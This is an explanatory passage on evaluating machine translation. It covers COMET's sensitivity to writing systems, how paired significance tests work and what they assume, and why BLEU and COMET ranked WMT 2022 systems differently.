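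*Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) found that the system with the highest COMET quality estimate for Fongbe, a language of Benin, was the worst by every other measure. COMET can also be unreliable for familiar languages if the texts are unusual. *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) measured a correlation with human scores of only 0.212 for CometKiwi and 0.055 for xCOMET on 1,444 Chinese–English pairs from social media.

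Salvin and Hingmire (2026), in *Making COMET Comparable Across Scripts*, tested the effect of the writing system separately. They took English segments with translations into five Indian languages and MQM ratings, 1,400 per language, and used a program to rewrite the translations and references in Latin letters. The words and their meaning stayed the same, and so did the ratings. The COMET-22 scores did not:

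| Language | Original script | Latin script | Rank correlation with people, original | Rank correlation with people, Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarati | 85.7 | 70.6 | 0.590 | 0.341 |
| Tamil | 84.9 | 77.7 | 0.629 | 0.240 |
| Malayalam | 84.1 | 70.1 | 0.651 | 0.460 |
| Marathi | 71.9 | 72.9 | 0.487 | 0.278 |
| Hindi | 71.8 | 68.3 | 0.422 | 0.230 |

Salvin and Hingmire blame the tokeniser, which cuts unfamiliar spellings into short pieces that carry little meaning. Romanised Tamil needed 78% more tokens per word than Tamil script. BLEU and chrF have no such tokeniser, and their agreement with people changed by less than 0.07. In Marathi, the average score rose by a point while agreement with people fell by 0.21, so the average is a poor guide to the damage.

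Nobody rated the romanised text, a weakness the paper acknowledges. Annotators might have found it harder to read and scored it lower, although that would probably have affected the other metrics' agreement too. The evidence on original scripts is less direct. For one English sentence about hydrogen ions, the Malayalam translation scored 95.6 and the Hindi one 33.0, though annotators found no errors in either. Such examples show that scores can differ for reasons other than quality, but Hindi and Malayalam differ in more than script.

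The COMET-QN correction adjusts finished COMET scores. It ranks the scores within each combination of language and script, then replaces each one with the score at the same relative position in a shared distribution. This raised the rank correlation with human ratings across all languages and scripts together from 0.300 to 0.399. The correlation within one language stayed the same because the order of the translations did not change. A second model was trained on token statistics to recover some of the lost agreement with human ratings. It regained 17% of that agreement on average for languages it had not seen, but reduced agreement for Marathi.

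COMET-QN also relies on the assumption that translations into each language are about equally good. If the Hindi systems are worse, its scores won't show it. And although it keeps individual translations in the same order, it can reverse the order of two systems. Suppose system A scores 90 and 50 on two segments and system B scores 72 and 66, so A averages 70 and B averages 69. If the correction turns 90, 72, 66 and 50 into 88, 70, 64 and 30, the translations stay in the same order, but A now averages 59 and B averages 67.

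## Paired significance tests and what they assume

A paired significance test estimates how easily one system's lead over another could have arisen by chance from the choice of texts. It works on one metric's scores at a time and takes those scores as given.

### The null hypothesis and the p-value

The null hypothesis is that the two systems do not really differ, which in translation research usually means that either system could just as well have produced any of the outputs. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis and call the difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

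A p-value of 0.03 means that if the two systems were equally good, a lead at least this large would occur 3% of the time. It is often misread as the probability that the lead is due to chance, including in the documentation that Rei and colleagues publish with COMET. The calculation assumes that only chance is at work, so it cannot measure how likely that assumption is. Suppose a laboratory tries 100 changes to its system, of which 10 help, and the test detects eight of those. At the 0.05 threshold, it will also find a difference for an average of 4.5 of the 90 useless changes, so more than a third of the significant results will be false alarms.

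A significance test can easily miss a real difference between two systems when the test set is small, so a p-value above 0.05 does not show that they are equally good. When the test set is very large, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

### Why the tests compare text by text

Koehn (2004), in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, measured how much BLEU depends on the choice of texts. He trained the same kind of system to translate into English from each of ten European languages, and had each system translate the same 30,000 sentences from its own source language. He then divided the sentences into 100 test sets of 300. When each set was a run of consecutive sentences, the Spanish system's BLEU score ranged from 21 to 37. When he drew each set from all over the collection, the score ranged only from 27 to 31.

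Even the smaller range is twice the Spanish system's 2.0-point lead over the Danish one on the full collection. Yet the Spanish system scored higher on 99 of the 100 mixed sets, because a set that was hard for one system was usually hard for the other.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) show in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that pairing is not guaranteed to be more efficient for every pair of systems, though they found that it generally was on WMT data. WMT collected its human ratings with unpaired designs from 2020 to 2023 and with paired designs in 2024 and 2025.

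### Paired bootstrap

Koehn's test builds many new test sets from the one that the researcher already has:

1. Translate the test set of n segments with both systems.
2. Draw n segments at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Some segments will appear several times and others not at all.
3. Score both systems on the drawn segments.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 1,000 times.
5. Count how often each system is ahead. If one leads in at least 95% of the new sets, conclude that it is better at the 95% level.

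The test relies on the assumption that redrawing from the same 300 sentences makes the scores vary about as much as collecting 300 new sentences each time would. Koehn checked this by treating the result on all 30,000 sentences as the truth. These are the verdicts from the 100 mixed sets of 300 sentences:

| Comparison | BLEU difference on 30,000 sentences | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
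|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish and Danish | 2.0 | 65 | 0 | 35 |
| Portuguese and Danish | 0.5 | 12 | 1 | 87 |

With ten times as many sentences, the test settled the second comparison in only 30% of cases. Across nine pairs of systems, its conclusions were correct slightly more often than its stated confidence implied. When one system led in 90% to 94.9% of the resampled sets, it was the better one 95% of the time. However, the systems in all nine pairs really differed, so the experiment could not measure how often the bootstrap finds a difference between equal systems.

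### Approximate randomisation

Riezler and Maxwell (2005), in *On Some Pitfalls in Automatic Evaluation and Significance Testing for MT*, recommended a test that simulates the null hypothesis directly. If the systems do not differ, it should not matter which system each translation is attributed to.

1. Compute the difference between the two systems' scores and ignore its sign.
2. For each segment, swap the two systems' translations with a probability of one half.
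3. Compute the difference again on the shuffled outputs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 R times, and count the number of times, c, that the shuffled difference is at least as large as the original.
5. Calculate p = (c + 1) / (R + 1).

Adding one to both numbers counts the original arrangement as one of the shuffles, so p can never be zero. With n segments there are 2ⁿ possible arrangements, far too many to try on a real test set. With five segments there are only 32, so an invented example can cover them all:

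| Segment | System A | System B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 79 | 5 |
| 2 | 71 | 67 | 4 |
| 3 | 88 | 90 | −2 |
| 4 | 62 | 60 | 2 |
| 5 | 90 | 89 | 1 |
| Average | 79 | 77 | 2 |

Swapping the translations of a segment reverses the sign of its difference. The five differences add up to 10, so the question is how many of the 32 sign patterns give a total of at least 10 in either direction. Four of them favour A:

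| Signs of segments 1 to 5 | Total |
|---|---|
| + + + + + | 14 |
| + + + + − | 12 |
| + + + − + | 10 |
| + + − + + (the original result) | 10 |

The four mirror images favour B by the same amounts, so the p-value is 8/32, or 0.25, and A's lead is not significant. Even if A had won all five segments, the p-value would have been 2/32, or 0.0625. That is the smallest possible p-value in this two-sided test with five segments, so no difference can be significant at the 0.05 level, however large the gap.

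The bootstrap would have been much more favourable to A. Resampling these five segments gives 5⁵, or 3,125, equally likely draws, and A leads in 94.8% of them, just short of Koehn's threshold. The bootstrap assumes that the five differences, only one of which favours B, are representative of all possible texts, which is risky with so few observations.

### Paired t-test and Wilcoxon test

The paired t-test replaces the resampling with a formula:

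1. Subtract B's score from A's on each of the n segments.
2. Compute the mean d and the standard deviation s of these differences.
3. Calculate t = d / (s / √n), which is the mean difference divided by its standard error.
4. Use Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom to find the probability of a value at least this far from zero.

In the example, d is 2 and s is 2.74, so t is 1.63 and p is 0.18. The t-test assumes that the average difference is approximately normally distributed, which is usually reasonable with several hundred independent segments but hard to justify with five.

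The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses ranks instead of the mean and standard deviation:

1. Subtract B's score from A's on each segment.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs. Tied differences share the average of their ranks.
3. Add up the ranks of the segments that A won, and do the same for B.
4. Find how often random signs would make the two sums at least this unequal.

Here the sums are 12.5 for A and 2.5 for B, and p is again 0.25.

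Using ranks makes the Wilcoxon test less sensitive to extreme scores, which helps when a few ratings are unreliable but can mislead when the extremes are real. Suppose A beats B by one point on 19 segments and loses by 30 on the twentieth, where A left out most of the text. B's average is 0.55 points higher, but the Wilcoxon test shows a significant advantage for A (p < 0.001).

To support a claim about average quality, the randomisation test also requires the differences to be spread symmetrically around their mean, as Gao and colleagues explain. Rare severe failures break that symmetry, and a sample may not contain any. If a system fails badly on one text in 100, a test set of 50 texts has about a 60% chance of containing no failures.

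All these procedures also assume that segments are independent. Koehn's consecutive sentences violate this assumption because neighbouring sentences share a topic and style. The problem becomes serious when a test set consists of a few long documents.

### Why BLEU needs resampling and COMET does not

COMET's score for a test set is the average of its segment scores, according to Unbabel's *Running COMET*. The difference between two systems' scores is therefore the average of their segment differences, which is the quantity the paired t-test uses. Bootstrap and randomisation tests also work.

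Pooled BLEU is not an average of segment scores, so the t-test formula does not apply. A t-test on sentence-level BLEU scores would test their average, which is a different metric.

Resampling avoids the problem because it only requires a score for each new test set. The software stores ten numbers per segment: the matches and totals for each of the four n-gram lengths, and the lengths of the output and the reference. For each resample, it draws or swaps these sets of numbers, adds them up and applies the BLEU formula, without translating the text or counting the n-grams again.

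### How much the choice of test matters

Riezler and Maxwell tested how often the bootstrap and approximate randomisation find a difference between equal systems. They built six versions of a translation system that differed only in redundant components, and compared the first with each of the others. They scored the systems with NIST, a relative of BLEU that gives more weight to rare word sequences. The bootstrap produced p-values about half as large as those from approximate randomisation, so they concluded that the bootstrap finds differences too readily.

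Graham, Mathur and Baldwin (2014), in *Randomized Significance Tests in Machine Translation*, found a flaw in that comparison. The published bootstrap procedure in effect counted large differences in one direction only, while the randomisation test counted both. Doubling the bootstrap's p-values puts them on the same footing:

| Versions compared | Randomisation | Bootstrap, as published | Bootstrap, doubled |
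|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.030 | 0.014 | 0.028 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.026 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.050 | 0.028 | 0.056 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.079 | 0.039 | 0.078 |
| 1 and 6 | 0.028 | 0.013 | 0.026 |

Graham and colleagues then ran a larger comparison on the systems from WMT 2012, 12 for Spanish to English and 11 for English to Spanish. They collected more than 140,000 human judgements of adequacy and fluency and used them to test which systems differed. They then applied three significance tests to four automatic metrics: Koehn's paired bootstrap, a corrected version of the other bootstrap, and approximate randomisation.

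The three tests almost always gave the same result. With BLEU and a threshold of 0.05, each matched the human verdict on 53 of the 66 Spanish-to-English pairs (80%) and 34 of the 55 English-to-Spanish pairs (62%). The confidence interval for the 62% figure runs from 48% to 75%, so the tests may have done no better than a coin toss on the English-to-Spanish pairs. Graham and colleagues concluded that a better significance test cannot make up for a flawed metric.

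### What the standard tools do

| Tool | Metrics | Test | Default number of resamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SacreBLEU | BLEU, chrF, TER | Paired bootstrap | 1,000 |
| SacreBLEU | BLEU, chrF, TER | Approximate randomisation | 10,000 |
| comet-compare | COMET models | Paired t-test and bootstrap | not given in the documentation |

Translation error rate (TER) counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference. SacreBLEU uses the first system on the command line as the baseline and compares each of the others with it. It also uses a fixed random seed, so the same files give the same p-value every time.

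Its documentation compares an English-to-German system from WMT 2017 with an online service that scored 0.1 higher on BLEU and 0.4 higher on chrF:

| Test | p-value for BLEU | p-value for chrF |
|---|---|---|
| Paired bootstrap | 0.3077 | 0.0240 |
| Approximate randomisation | 0.8066 | 0.0385 |

Both tests find a difference under chrF and none under BLEU, but their p-values for BLEU are far apart. The one-directional formula that Graham and colleagues criticised would explain this. SacreBLEU's bootstrap reproduces the results of *bootstrap-hypothesis-difference-significance.pl*, a script from the older translation toolkit Moses. Fishel changed the script's calculation in 2008 to follow Riezler and Maxwell. If the score differences are roughly normally distributed, their formula turns a two-sided p-value of 0.8066 into about 0.30 and 0.0385 into about 0.02, both close to the bootstrap's results.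 A p-value of 0.03 from SacreBLEU's bootstrap may therefore correspond to about 0.06 in a two-sided test, so approximate randomisation is the safer choice.

The number of resamples matters when a study compares many systems. Fifteen systems form 105 pairs, and Riezler and Maxwell calculate the chance of at least one false alarm at the 0.05 threshold as 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁵, or 99.5%. This assumes the comparisons are independent, and pairs that share a system are not, but the risk is still high. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which here gives about 0.0005. With 1,000 resamples, the lowest p-value SacreBLEU's bootstrap can produce is about 0.001, so no difference would pass. With 10,000, the lowest is about 0.0001, which is below the corrected threshold.

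These tools make it easy to run significance tests with several metrics, and the results often differ. *An Automatic Evaluation of the WMT22 General Machine Translation Task* (2022) used both tools with their default settings. For English to Russian, BLEU showed a cluster of similar systems, while COMET showed significant differences between almost all of them.

### Texts, training runs and the metric itself

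A score difference can be misleading because of the choice of test texts, random variation in training, or bias in the metric. Paired significance tests account only for the choice of texts.

Training usually involves chance, so running the same recipe twice produces two systems of different quality. Clark, Dyer and colleagues (2011), in *Better Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Machine Translation*, measured this with the statistical systems of the time, whose final training stage searched for good settings partly at random. They repeated that stage 300 times for each of two Chinese-to-English systems and 50 times for each of two German-to-English ones. System B was better on average in both pairs, by 1.5 and 0.2 BLEU points. The p-value depended heavily on which runs they compared:

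| Runs compared | Chinese to English | German to English |
|---|---|---|
| A lucky run of A with an unlucky run of B | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| The median run of each | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| An unlucky run of A with a lucky run of B | 0.0003 | 0.003 |

Pairing cannot remove this variation, because A's and B's training runs vary independently. For German-to-English, the scores of repeated runs had standard deviations of about 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B. The difference between one run of each therefore has a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.2²), or about 0.22, slightly more than the real gain. Clark and colleagues recommend at least three runs of each system, and more when the expected gain is small.

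The quality of a neural system also depends on chance, for instance on its initial weights and the order of its training examples. Showing that a new training method works better takes several training runs, because one good run may have been luck. A buyer choosing between two finished systems does not need to retrain them, but should test more than one set of translations from any system that samples its output at random, as language models often do.

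The metric's bias is harder to deal with because a larger test set does not reduce it and only makes a wrong result look more certain.

In *To Ship or Not to Ship*, Kocmi and colleagues measured how much a significance test helps. Across 3,344 pairs of systems, COMET agreed with human annotators on the better system in 83.4% of cases and BLEU in 74.6%. When they kept only the pairs for which a paired bootstrap found a significant difference, agreement rose to 95.1% for COMET and 83.4% for BLEU. A significant BLEU difference was thus about as reliable as an untested COMET difference, and it still favored the system that annotators did not prefer in one case out of six. Among the pairs for which the test found no significant difference, human judgments did differ significantly in 17.3% of cases for COMET and 27.4% for BLEU.

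Correcting a metric's bias requires human ratings for only some segments. Gao and colleagues combine a small rated sample with a large unrated one. Suppose system A leads by 2.0 points on a metric over 10,000 unrated segments. On 500 other segments that people have rated on the same scale, A leads by 2.5 points on the metric but by 0.8 in the human ratings. The metric overstates A's lead by 1.7 points on the rated segments, so the corrected estimate for the large sample is 2.0 − 1.7 = 0.3 points.

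The full method also multiplies the metric's scores by the weight that minimises the variance of the estimate. When the unrated sample is much larger than the rated one, the share of human ratings saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the metric's segment differences and those in the human ratings. A correlation of 0.5 saves about a quarter of the ratings. The significance test then applies to the difference in human ratings, but any bias in those ratings remains.

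## The ways BLEU and COMET disagree, and how often

Anyone who scores the same two systems with BLEU and COMET and tests both differences gets two gaps and two test results, which can conflict in four ways. These examples come from the general translation task of WMT 2022:

| Disagreement | What happens | Systems | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same order, different gap | The same system leads, by a different amount | Czech to English: Online-W and JDExploreAcademy | 68.7 and 60.9 | 77.5 and 74.8 |
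| Order disagreement | Each metric puts a different system ahead | Ukrainian to English: Lan-Bridge and Online-B | 44.6 and 44.4 | 62.4 and 62.6 |
| Verdict disagreement | The test finds a difference under one metric only | English to Russian: Online-G and Lan-Bridge | 32.8 and 32.6 | 73.2 and 67.4 |
| Significant differences in opposite directions | The test finds a difference under both metrics, but in favour of different systems | Czech to Ukrainian: Online-B and AMU | 38.3 and 34.7 | 94.3 and 99.4 |

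Names beginning with "Online" stand for public translation services, which WMT identifies only by letter. AMU is a system from Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań.

BLEU and COMET have no common unit, so they can show gaps of different sizes between two systems without disagreeing about which is better. For Czech to English, Online-W led JDExploreAcademy by 7.8 BLEU points and 2.7 COMET points, and JDExploreAcademy led the weakest system by 24.1 BLEU points and 55.5 COMET points. One BLEU point therefore corresponded to about a third of a COMET point at the top of the table and more than two COMET points further down.

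Order disagreement can be just as harmless. Lan-Bridge and Online-B were 0.2 points apart on each metric, in opposite directions, so neither score is a reason to choose one over the other. Verdict disagreement is harder to dismiss, because one metric may have failed to detect a real difference, or the difference may be an artefact of the other metric.

The most serious disagreements are those in which BLEU and COMET both show significant differences, but in opposite directions. An author who reported only BLEU could claim a significant win for Online-B, and one who reported only COMET could claim one for AMU.

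BLEU and COMET can also disagree about both which system is better and whether the difference is significant for the same pair of systems. For English to Czech, Online-B led Online-W by 3.4 points on BLEU, a significant difference, while Online-W led by 0.4 on COMET, which was not significant.

### Eleven different winners in 21 directions

The examples come from Benjamin Marie's *An Automatic Evaluation of the WMT22 General Machine Translation Task*, which covers 185 systems and 21 translation directions. Marie scored every system with BLEU, chrF and COMET, then compared every pair of systems within each direction using a paired bootstrap. The COMET model was wmt20-comet-da, an older model whose scores have no fixed limits. Its scores ranged from −152.7 to 104.9, so a one-point difference is not equivalent to one point on COMET-22's scale.

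BLEU and chrF had the same winner in 20 of the 21 directions. In 11 directions, COMET's winner was neither BLEU's nor chrF's. Some of these disagreements were as small as the one for Ukrainian to English. Others were large. For English to Chinese, Online-B led LanguageX by 7.1 points on BLEU and trailed it by 2.1 on COMET.

All three metrics agreed on a single, significantly best system in only five directions: Czech to English, French to German, English to Livonian, Yakut to Russian and English to Ukrainian. The six systems in the English-to-Russian BLEU cluster were within 0.8 points of one another on BLEU but spread over 7.7 points on COMET.

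Counting how often BLEU and COMET pick different winners exaggerates their disagreement, because the best systems tend to be close. Marie's score tables contain 833 pairs of systems, and the two metrics put 138 of them, about one in six, in opposite order. This count treats scores that are equal to one decimal place as agreement. The rate varied widely, with two of 55 pairs in opposite order for Czech to English and 20 of 66 for English to Chinese.

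Few of these reversals were statistically significant under both metrics. In Marie's tests, every BLEU difference above 0.9 points and every COMET difference above 2.6 was significant. By those thresholds, at least 21 system pairs, about 2.5% of the total, had a significant BLEU difference favoring one system and a significant COMET difference favoring the other. These pairs came from eight translation directions. The true number is probably higher, because many smaller differences were also significant. Online-W appears in eight of the 21 pairs and AMU in four, always with the higher COMET score.

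*To Ship or Not to Ship*, an older and larger comparison by Kocmi and colleagues, found that COMET agreed with human annotators on 83.4% of system pairs and BLEU on 74.6%. The two metrics must therefore have ordered between 8.8% and 42% of pairs differently. The lower bound is the difference between the two agreement rates, because metrics that order a pair the same way are right or wrong together. The upper bound is the sum of their error rates, 16.6% and 25.4%, because exactly one metric is wrong whenever they disagree. Marie's one in six falls inside this range.

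The choice of COMET model slightly affects the number of disagreements. Marie rescored all the systems with four other COMET models and got similar rankings. AMU stayed first for Czech to Ukrainian under all five. But for English to Czech, two of the newer models ranked Online-B first, as BLEU does.

Newer systems still get conflicting rankings. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) applied several human evaluation protocols and metrics to eight systems and got rankings too inconsistent to show which was best. BLEU and COMET also often agree. *CLewR* (2026), which tests a way of training translation models, reports gains in both BLEU-based and COMET-based rankings. In *Translation Entropy* (2025), one of three systems came first on both metrics in both directions between English and French, though its lead was smaller on COMET.

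### Choosing translations by their COMET score

AMU's COMET scores have a simple explanation. In *Adam Mickiewicz University at WMT 2022*, Nowakowski, Pałka and colleagues (2022) describe how their system used metric-guided selection, which means producing many candidate translations and keeping the one that a metric scores highest:

1. A group of four models produced 200 candidate translations of each sentence, and a model that translated several sentences at a time added 50 more.
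2. A program scored the 250 candidates with quality estimation models, including two versions of COMET, and kept the best 50.
3. COMET compared each remaining candidate with all the others, treating them as references. The system kept the candidate with the highest average score.

The last step is called minimum Bayes risk decoding. It needs no human reference, because the other candidates take its place. The researchers measured its effect on development data, which they used to tune the system before the competition (COMET scores multiplied by 100):

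| Direction | Metric | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to Ukrainian | COMET | 85.2 | 92.4 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | BLEU | 24.85 | 24.50 |
| Ukrainian to Czech | COMET | 90.7 | 98.7 |
| Ukrainian to Czech | BLEU | 26.36 | 25.42 |

Selection raised COMET by more than seven points for Czech to Ukrainian and slightly lowered BLEU. AMU's lead over Online-B on the WMT test set was 5.1 COMET points. If selection raised COMET as much on that test set, AMU would have trailed Online-B on both metrics without it.

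Kocmi, Bawden and colleagues (2022) report in *Findings of the 2022 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT22)* that WMT's annotators gave Online-B an average rating of 84.6 and AMU 84.1. The difference was not significant, so the ratings do not settle which system is better.

Marie's study shows that using COMET to choose translations often lowers BLEU. He pooled the outputs of all the systems in each direction and used COMET to pick one translation per segment, again without a human reference. In 10 of the 21 directions, the combined output scored higher than every individual system on COMET but lower than the best one on BLEU. For Japanese to English, COMET rose from 42.1 to 48.6 and BLEU fell from 27.8 to 26.2.

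However, selection can also raise BLEU, as it did for Ukrainian to Czech, where the combined output gained 1.9 points. When Marie used COMET with access to the reference to choose the best translation of each segment, BLEU rose in every translation direction. This suggests the metrics mostly agree about which of several translations is better, although using the reference also made COMET favour translations with similar wording.

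### Free wording

Online-W, the other system behind many of the reversals, varies its wording more than its rivals do. The English source texts contained 122 repeated segments, such as stock phrases in customer chats. In Marie's count for English to German, Online-W translated 29 of them differently from one occurrence to the next, while every other system translated each one the same way every time. Online-W may take the surrounding text into account, or it may sample its output at random. Either way, it strays from the reference, whose translator also kept each translation the same. Online-W came eighth of nine systems on BLEU and first on COMET.

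Its BLEU deficit to Online-B was 3.4 points and its COMET lead 3.3, both significant. WMT's annotators found no significant difference between the two.

Differences in wording affect BLEU comparisons most when the systems are of different kinds. Two systems with the same architecture and similar training data tend to differ from the reference in similar ways, which lowers their BLEU scores by about the same amount. A general-purpose language model and a dedicated translation system have less in common, so their wording may lower one score more than the other.

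*ChatGPT as a Translation Engine* (Sutanto, Gatti De Giacomo and colleagues, 2025) compared four ChatGPT set-ups with two commercial services on Japanese–English translation, using five documents from each of five datasets. When the systems translated whole documents, all four set-ups scored lower than commercial System A on BLEU and higher on COMET. For example, ChatGPT-3.5 with a simple prompt scored 25.07 on BLEU against System A's 26.21, and 86.7 on COMET against 84.3.

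The COMET result depends almost entirely on one dataset. On the five news documents, System A's COMET score was 70.2 when it translated whole documents and 80.5 when it translated one sentence at a time, so something probably went wrong in the document run. Without the news documents, the picture is different:

| Document-level average | System A | ChatGPT-3.5, simple prompt |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, all five datasets | 26.2 | 25.1 |
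| COMET, all five datasets | 84.3 | 86.7 |
| BLEU, without news | 28.6 | 24.9 |
| COMET, without news | 87.8 | 87.9 |

COMET then gives the two systems about the same score, while BLEU scores System A much higher. The gap was widest on scientific abstracts, where System A led by 12.8 BLEU points but only 0.5 COMET points. Free wording would explain this, but the datasets are public, so one of the systems may have seen the reference translations during training. Sutanto and colleagues ran no significance tests, and the ChatGPT models were already old in 2025, so the study is better evidence of how the two metrics can come to rank systems differently than of how current systems compare.

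Rewording can also affect COMET. Zouhar and colleagues replaced the systems' translations with paraphrases and scored them again. CometKiwi's ranking changed more than COMET-22's, and it agreed much less with human annotators than before.

### Names, punctuation and encoding

Some changes affect BLEU but barely affect COMET. When Nowakowski and colleagues marked the names of people, places and organisations to help their models translate them better, BLEU for Czech to Ukrainian rose from 23.14 to 24.28, but COMET rose only from 83.56 to 83.62. They attribute the difference to COMET's weak sensitivity to errors in names, which earlier research had found. A wrong name can be a serious mistake, so BLEU may have been the more informative metric here.

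Punctuation can have the same effect without any gain in meaning. The French "l'eau" (water) can be written with a straight or a curly apostrophe. SacreBLEU's default tokeniser does not split the word at either one, so BLEU treats the two spellings as different words. To see how much such details matter, Marie standardised the punctuation in every system's output and removed invisible characters.

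For German to French, standardising the punctuation raised Online-A's BLEU score from 41.3 to 45.2, according to the study's results table. (The text gives the gain as 4.9 points rather than 3.9.) Online-W stayed at 43.6, so Online-A overtook it on BLEU. On COMET, Online-A moved from 52.3 to 52.5 and remained about 11 points behind. Online-W had led on both metrics before the change, so standardising the punctuation created the disagreement.

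For English to Czech, the same treatment lowered Online-Y's BLEU score by 1.4 points and its COMET score by 0.2. BLEU presumably fell because Online-Y's original punctuation matched the references better. Every BLEU difference above 0.9 points in the study was significant.

AMU's final processing step included restoring each language's required quotation marks and capital letters. On the Ukrainian-to-Czech development data, the step added 0.47 BLEU points and 0.09 COMET points. Readers may appreciate correct quotation marks, but a BLEU lead that comes from them is weak evidence that a system conveys meaning better.

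### References that favour one system

WMT 2022 had two references for English to Czech, labelled B and C, and annotators rated them along with the systems:

| Translation | Average human rating |
|---|---|
| Reference C | 91.2 |
| Online-W | 90.9 |
| Online-B | 85.3 |
| Reference B | 85.1 |

Online-W was significantly better than Reference B, so imitating that reference more closely would probably have made Online-W's translations worse. Online-B matched a reference word for word in 296 of 2,037 segments, and Online-W did so in 137. This helps explain why Online-B scored higher on BLEU while their COMET scores were almost equal.

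The matches might mean that a translator started from machine output similar to Online-B's, but the counts cannot prove it, since short segments often have only one obvious translation. The WMT22 organisers had a similar suspicion about the references in the Ukrainian-to-Czech test set. Native speakers who checked a sample reported that parts looked like edited machine translation. The translator denied it, and the organisers added about 800 segments from a different agency.

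Poor references are hard to identify in advance. The organisers had described the quality of Reference C as low and used grammar tools to correct it, yet annotators rated it above every system for English to Czech. *Recovered in Translation* (2026), which tested English-to-Ukrainian translation, concludes that the references in common benchmarks are not a gold standard and that the translation with the highest COMET score may still contain errors.

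A loosely translated reference can lower every system's scores without changing the systems' order. For English to Croatian, Kocmi and colleagues had references from professional translators and from students. The students followed the structure of the English text less closely, and every system scored lower against their translations on both COMET and chrF. BLEU and COMET rank systems differently when a reference is much closer to one system's wording than to another's.

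### Languages missing from COMET's training

Translation between Russian and Yakut, a language of Siberia with about 450,000 native speakers, shows what can happen when COMET lacks experience of a language. Two systems took part in both directions:

| Direction | System | chrF | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yakut to Russian | Online-G | 55.5 | 29.6 | 31.1 |
| Yakut to Russian | Lan-Bridge | 28.3 | 7.1 | −75.9 |
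| Russian to Yakut | Online-G | 47.0 | 14.7 | −17.1 |
| Russian to Yakut | Lan-Bridge | 56.6 | 15.3 | −48.0 |

For translation into Russian, Online-G was far ahead on every metric. For translation into Yakut, Lan-Bridge scored 9.6 points higher than Online-G on chrF but 30.9 points lower on COMET. All five COMET models ranked Online-G first, so switching to another of them would not have removed the conflict.

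XLM-RoBERTa, the language model inside COMET, was not trained on Yakut, so COMET has little basis for judging Yakut output or references. Its ranking therefore deserves less trust for Russian to Yakut than for Yakut to Russian. The chrF ranking may also be wrong, because a system can share many word endings with the reference and still get the meaning wrong. The official results include a human ranking for Yakut to Russian but none for Russian to Yakut.

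Learned metrics can also disagree with one another in such languages. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* reports correlations between pairs of metrics, based on about 14,000 paragraph scores per language pair. CometKiwi and xCOMET, which share the COMET design, had a correlation of 0.794 for Czech to Ukrainian but 0.030 for English to Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal. The correlation between xCOMET and a metric based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was −0.008 for Bhojpuri.

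Bhojpuri, Maasai and Marathi had the lowest correlations. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, the organisers used chrF++ instead, a version of chrF that also counts matching words and word pairs. Marathi had no reference translations, so they had to use quality estimation despite the low agreement.

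## Why a difference can be significant under one metric only

A paired significance test compares the score gap between two systems with how much that gap would vary across test sets. Both quantities differ between BLEU and COMET, so the gap between the same two sets of translations can be significant under one metric but not the other, even when both metrics give the same system the higher score.

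### The gap and its standard error

For COMET, which averages segment scores, the result depends on the ratio from the paired t-test:

z = d / (s / √n)

As before, d is the mean of the n segment differences, s is their standard deviation and s / √n is the standard error. With several hundred segments, the normal distribution gives almost the same p-values as the t-distribution, and a z of 1.96 or −1.96 gives a two-sided p-value of 0.05. For pooled BLEU, the standard error comes from resampling.

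In an invented example, systems A and B translate the same 400 segments. A leads by 0.004 on COMET's 0-to-1 scale, and the segment differences have a standard deviation of 0.04, so the standard error is 0.04/√400, or 0.002. On BLEU, A leads by 0.3 points with a standard error of 0.35.

| Metric | Segments | Gap | Standard error | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 400 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.046 |
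| BLEU | 400 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| COMET | 6,400 | 0.004 | 0.0005 | 8.0 | below 0.0001 |
| BLEU | 6,400 | 0.3 | 0.0875 | 3.4 | 0.0006 |

On 400 segments, A's lead is significant under COMET only. If the same systems were tested on 16 times as many segments of the same kind, both standard errors would shrink to a quarter and A's lead would be significant under both metrics. This assumes that the gaps stay the same size and that the segments are independent, which is doubtful if they come from a few long documents.

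The units make no difference. Multiplying COMET scores by 100 multiplies the gap and the standard error alike, and z is still 2.0.

Whether a gap is significant depends heavily on how strongly the two systems' scores are correlated across texts. If each system's COMET scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 and their correlation is r, the standard deviation of the per-text differences is s = 0.10 × √(2(1 − r)). A correlation of 0.92 gives the 0.04 in the example. With a correlation of 0.5, s would be 0.10, and the same gap would give a z of 0.8 instead of 2.0.

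Differences in BLEU are often noisier than differences in COMET, because a single harmless synonym can break up to ten n-gram matches for one system and none for the other. But a learned metric's scores can also jump between segments, and Marie's WMT 2022 comparison included system pairs whose difference was significant under BLEU alone.

Comparisons between similar systems are also less noisy. In *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) cite earlier work in which unrelated systems needed a BLEU gap about one third larger than related ones to reach the same p-value.

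In the same study, Kocmi and colleagues tested how test-set size affects the p-value. For three pairs of WMT 2023 systems, they drew test sets of increasing size, 50 times at each size, and scored them with CometKiwi. As the test sets grew, the average gap between the systems' scores hardly changed, but the p-value kept falling. Past the size of the real test set, they were reusing segments, which lowers the p-value without adding information.

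### Statistical power

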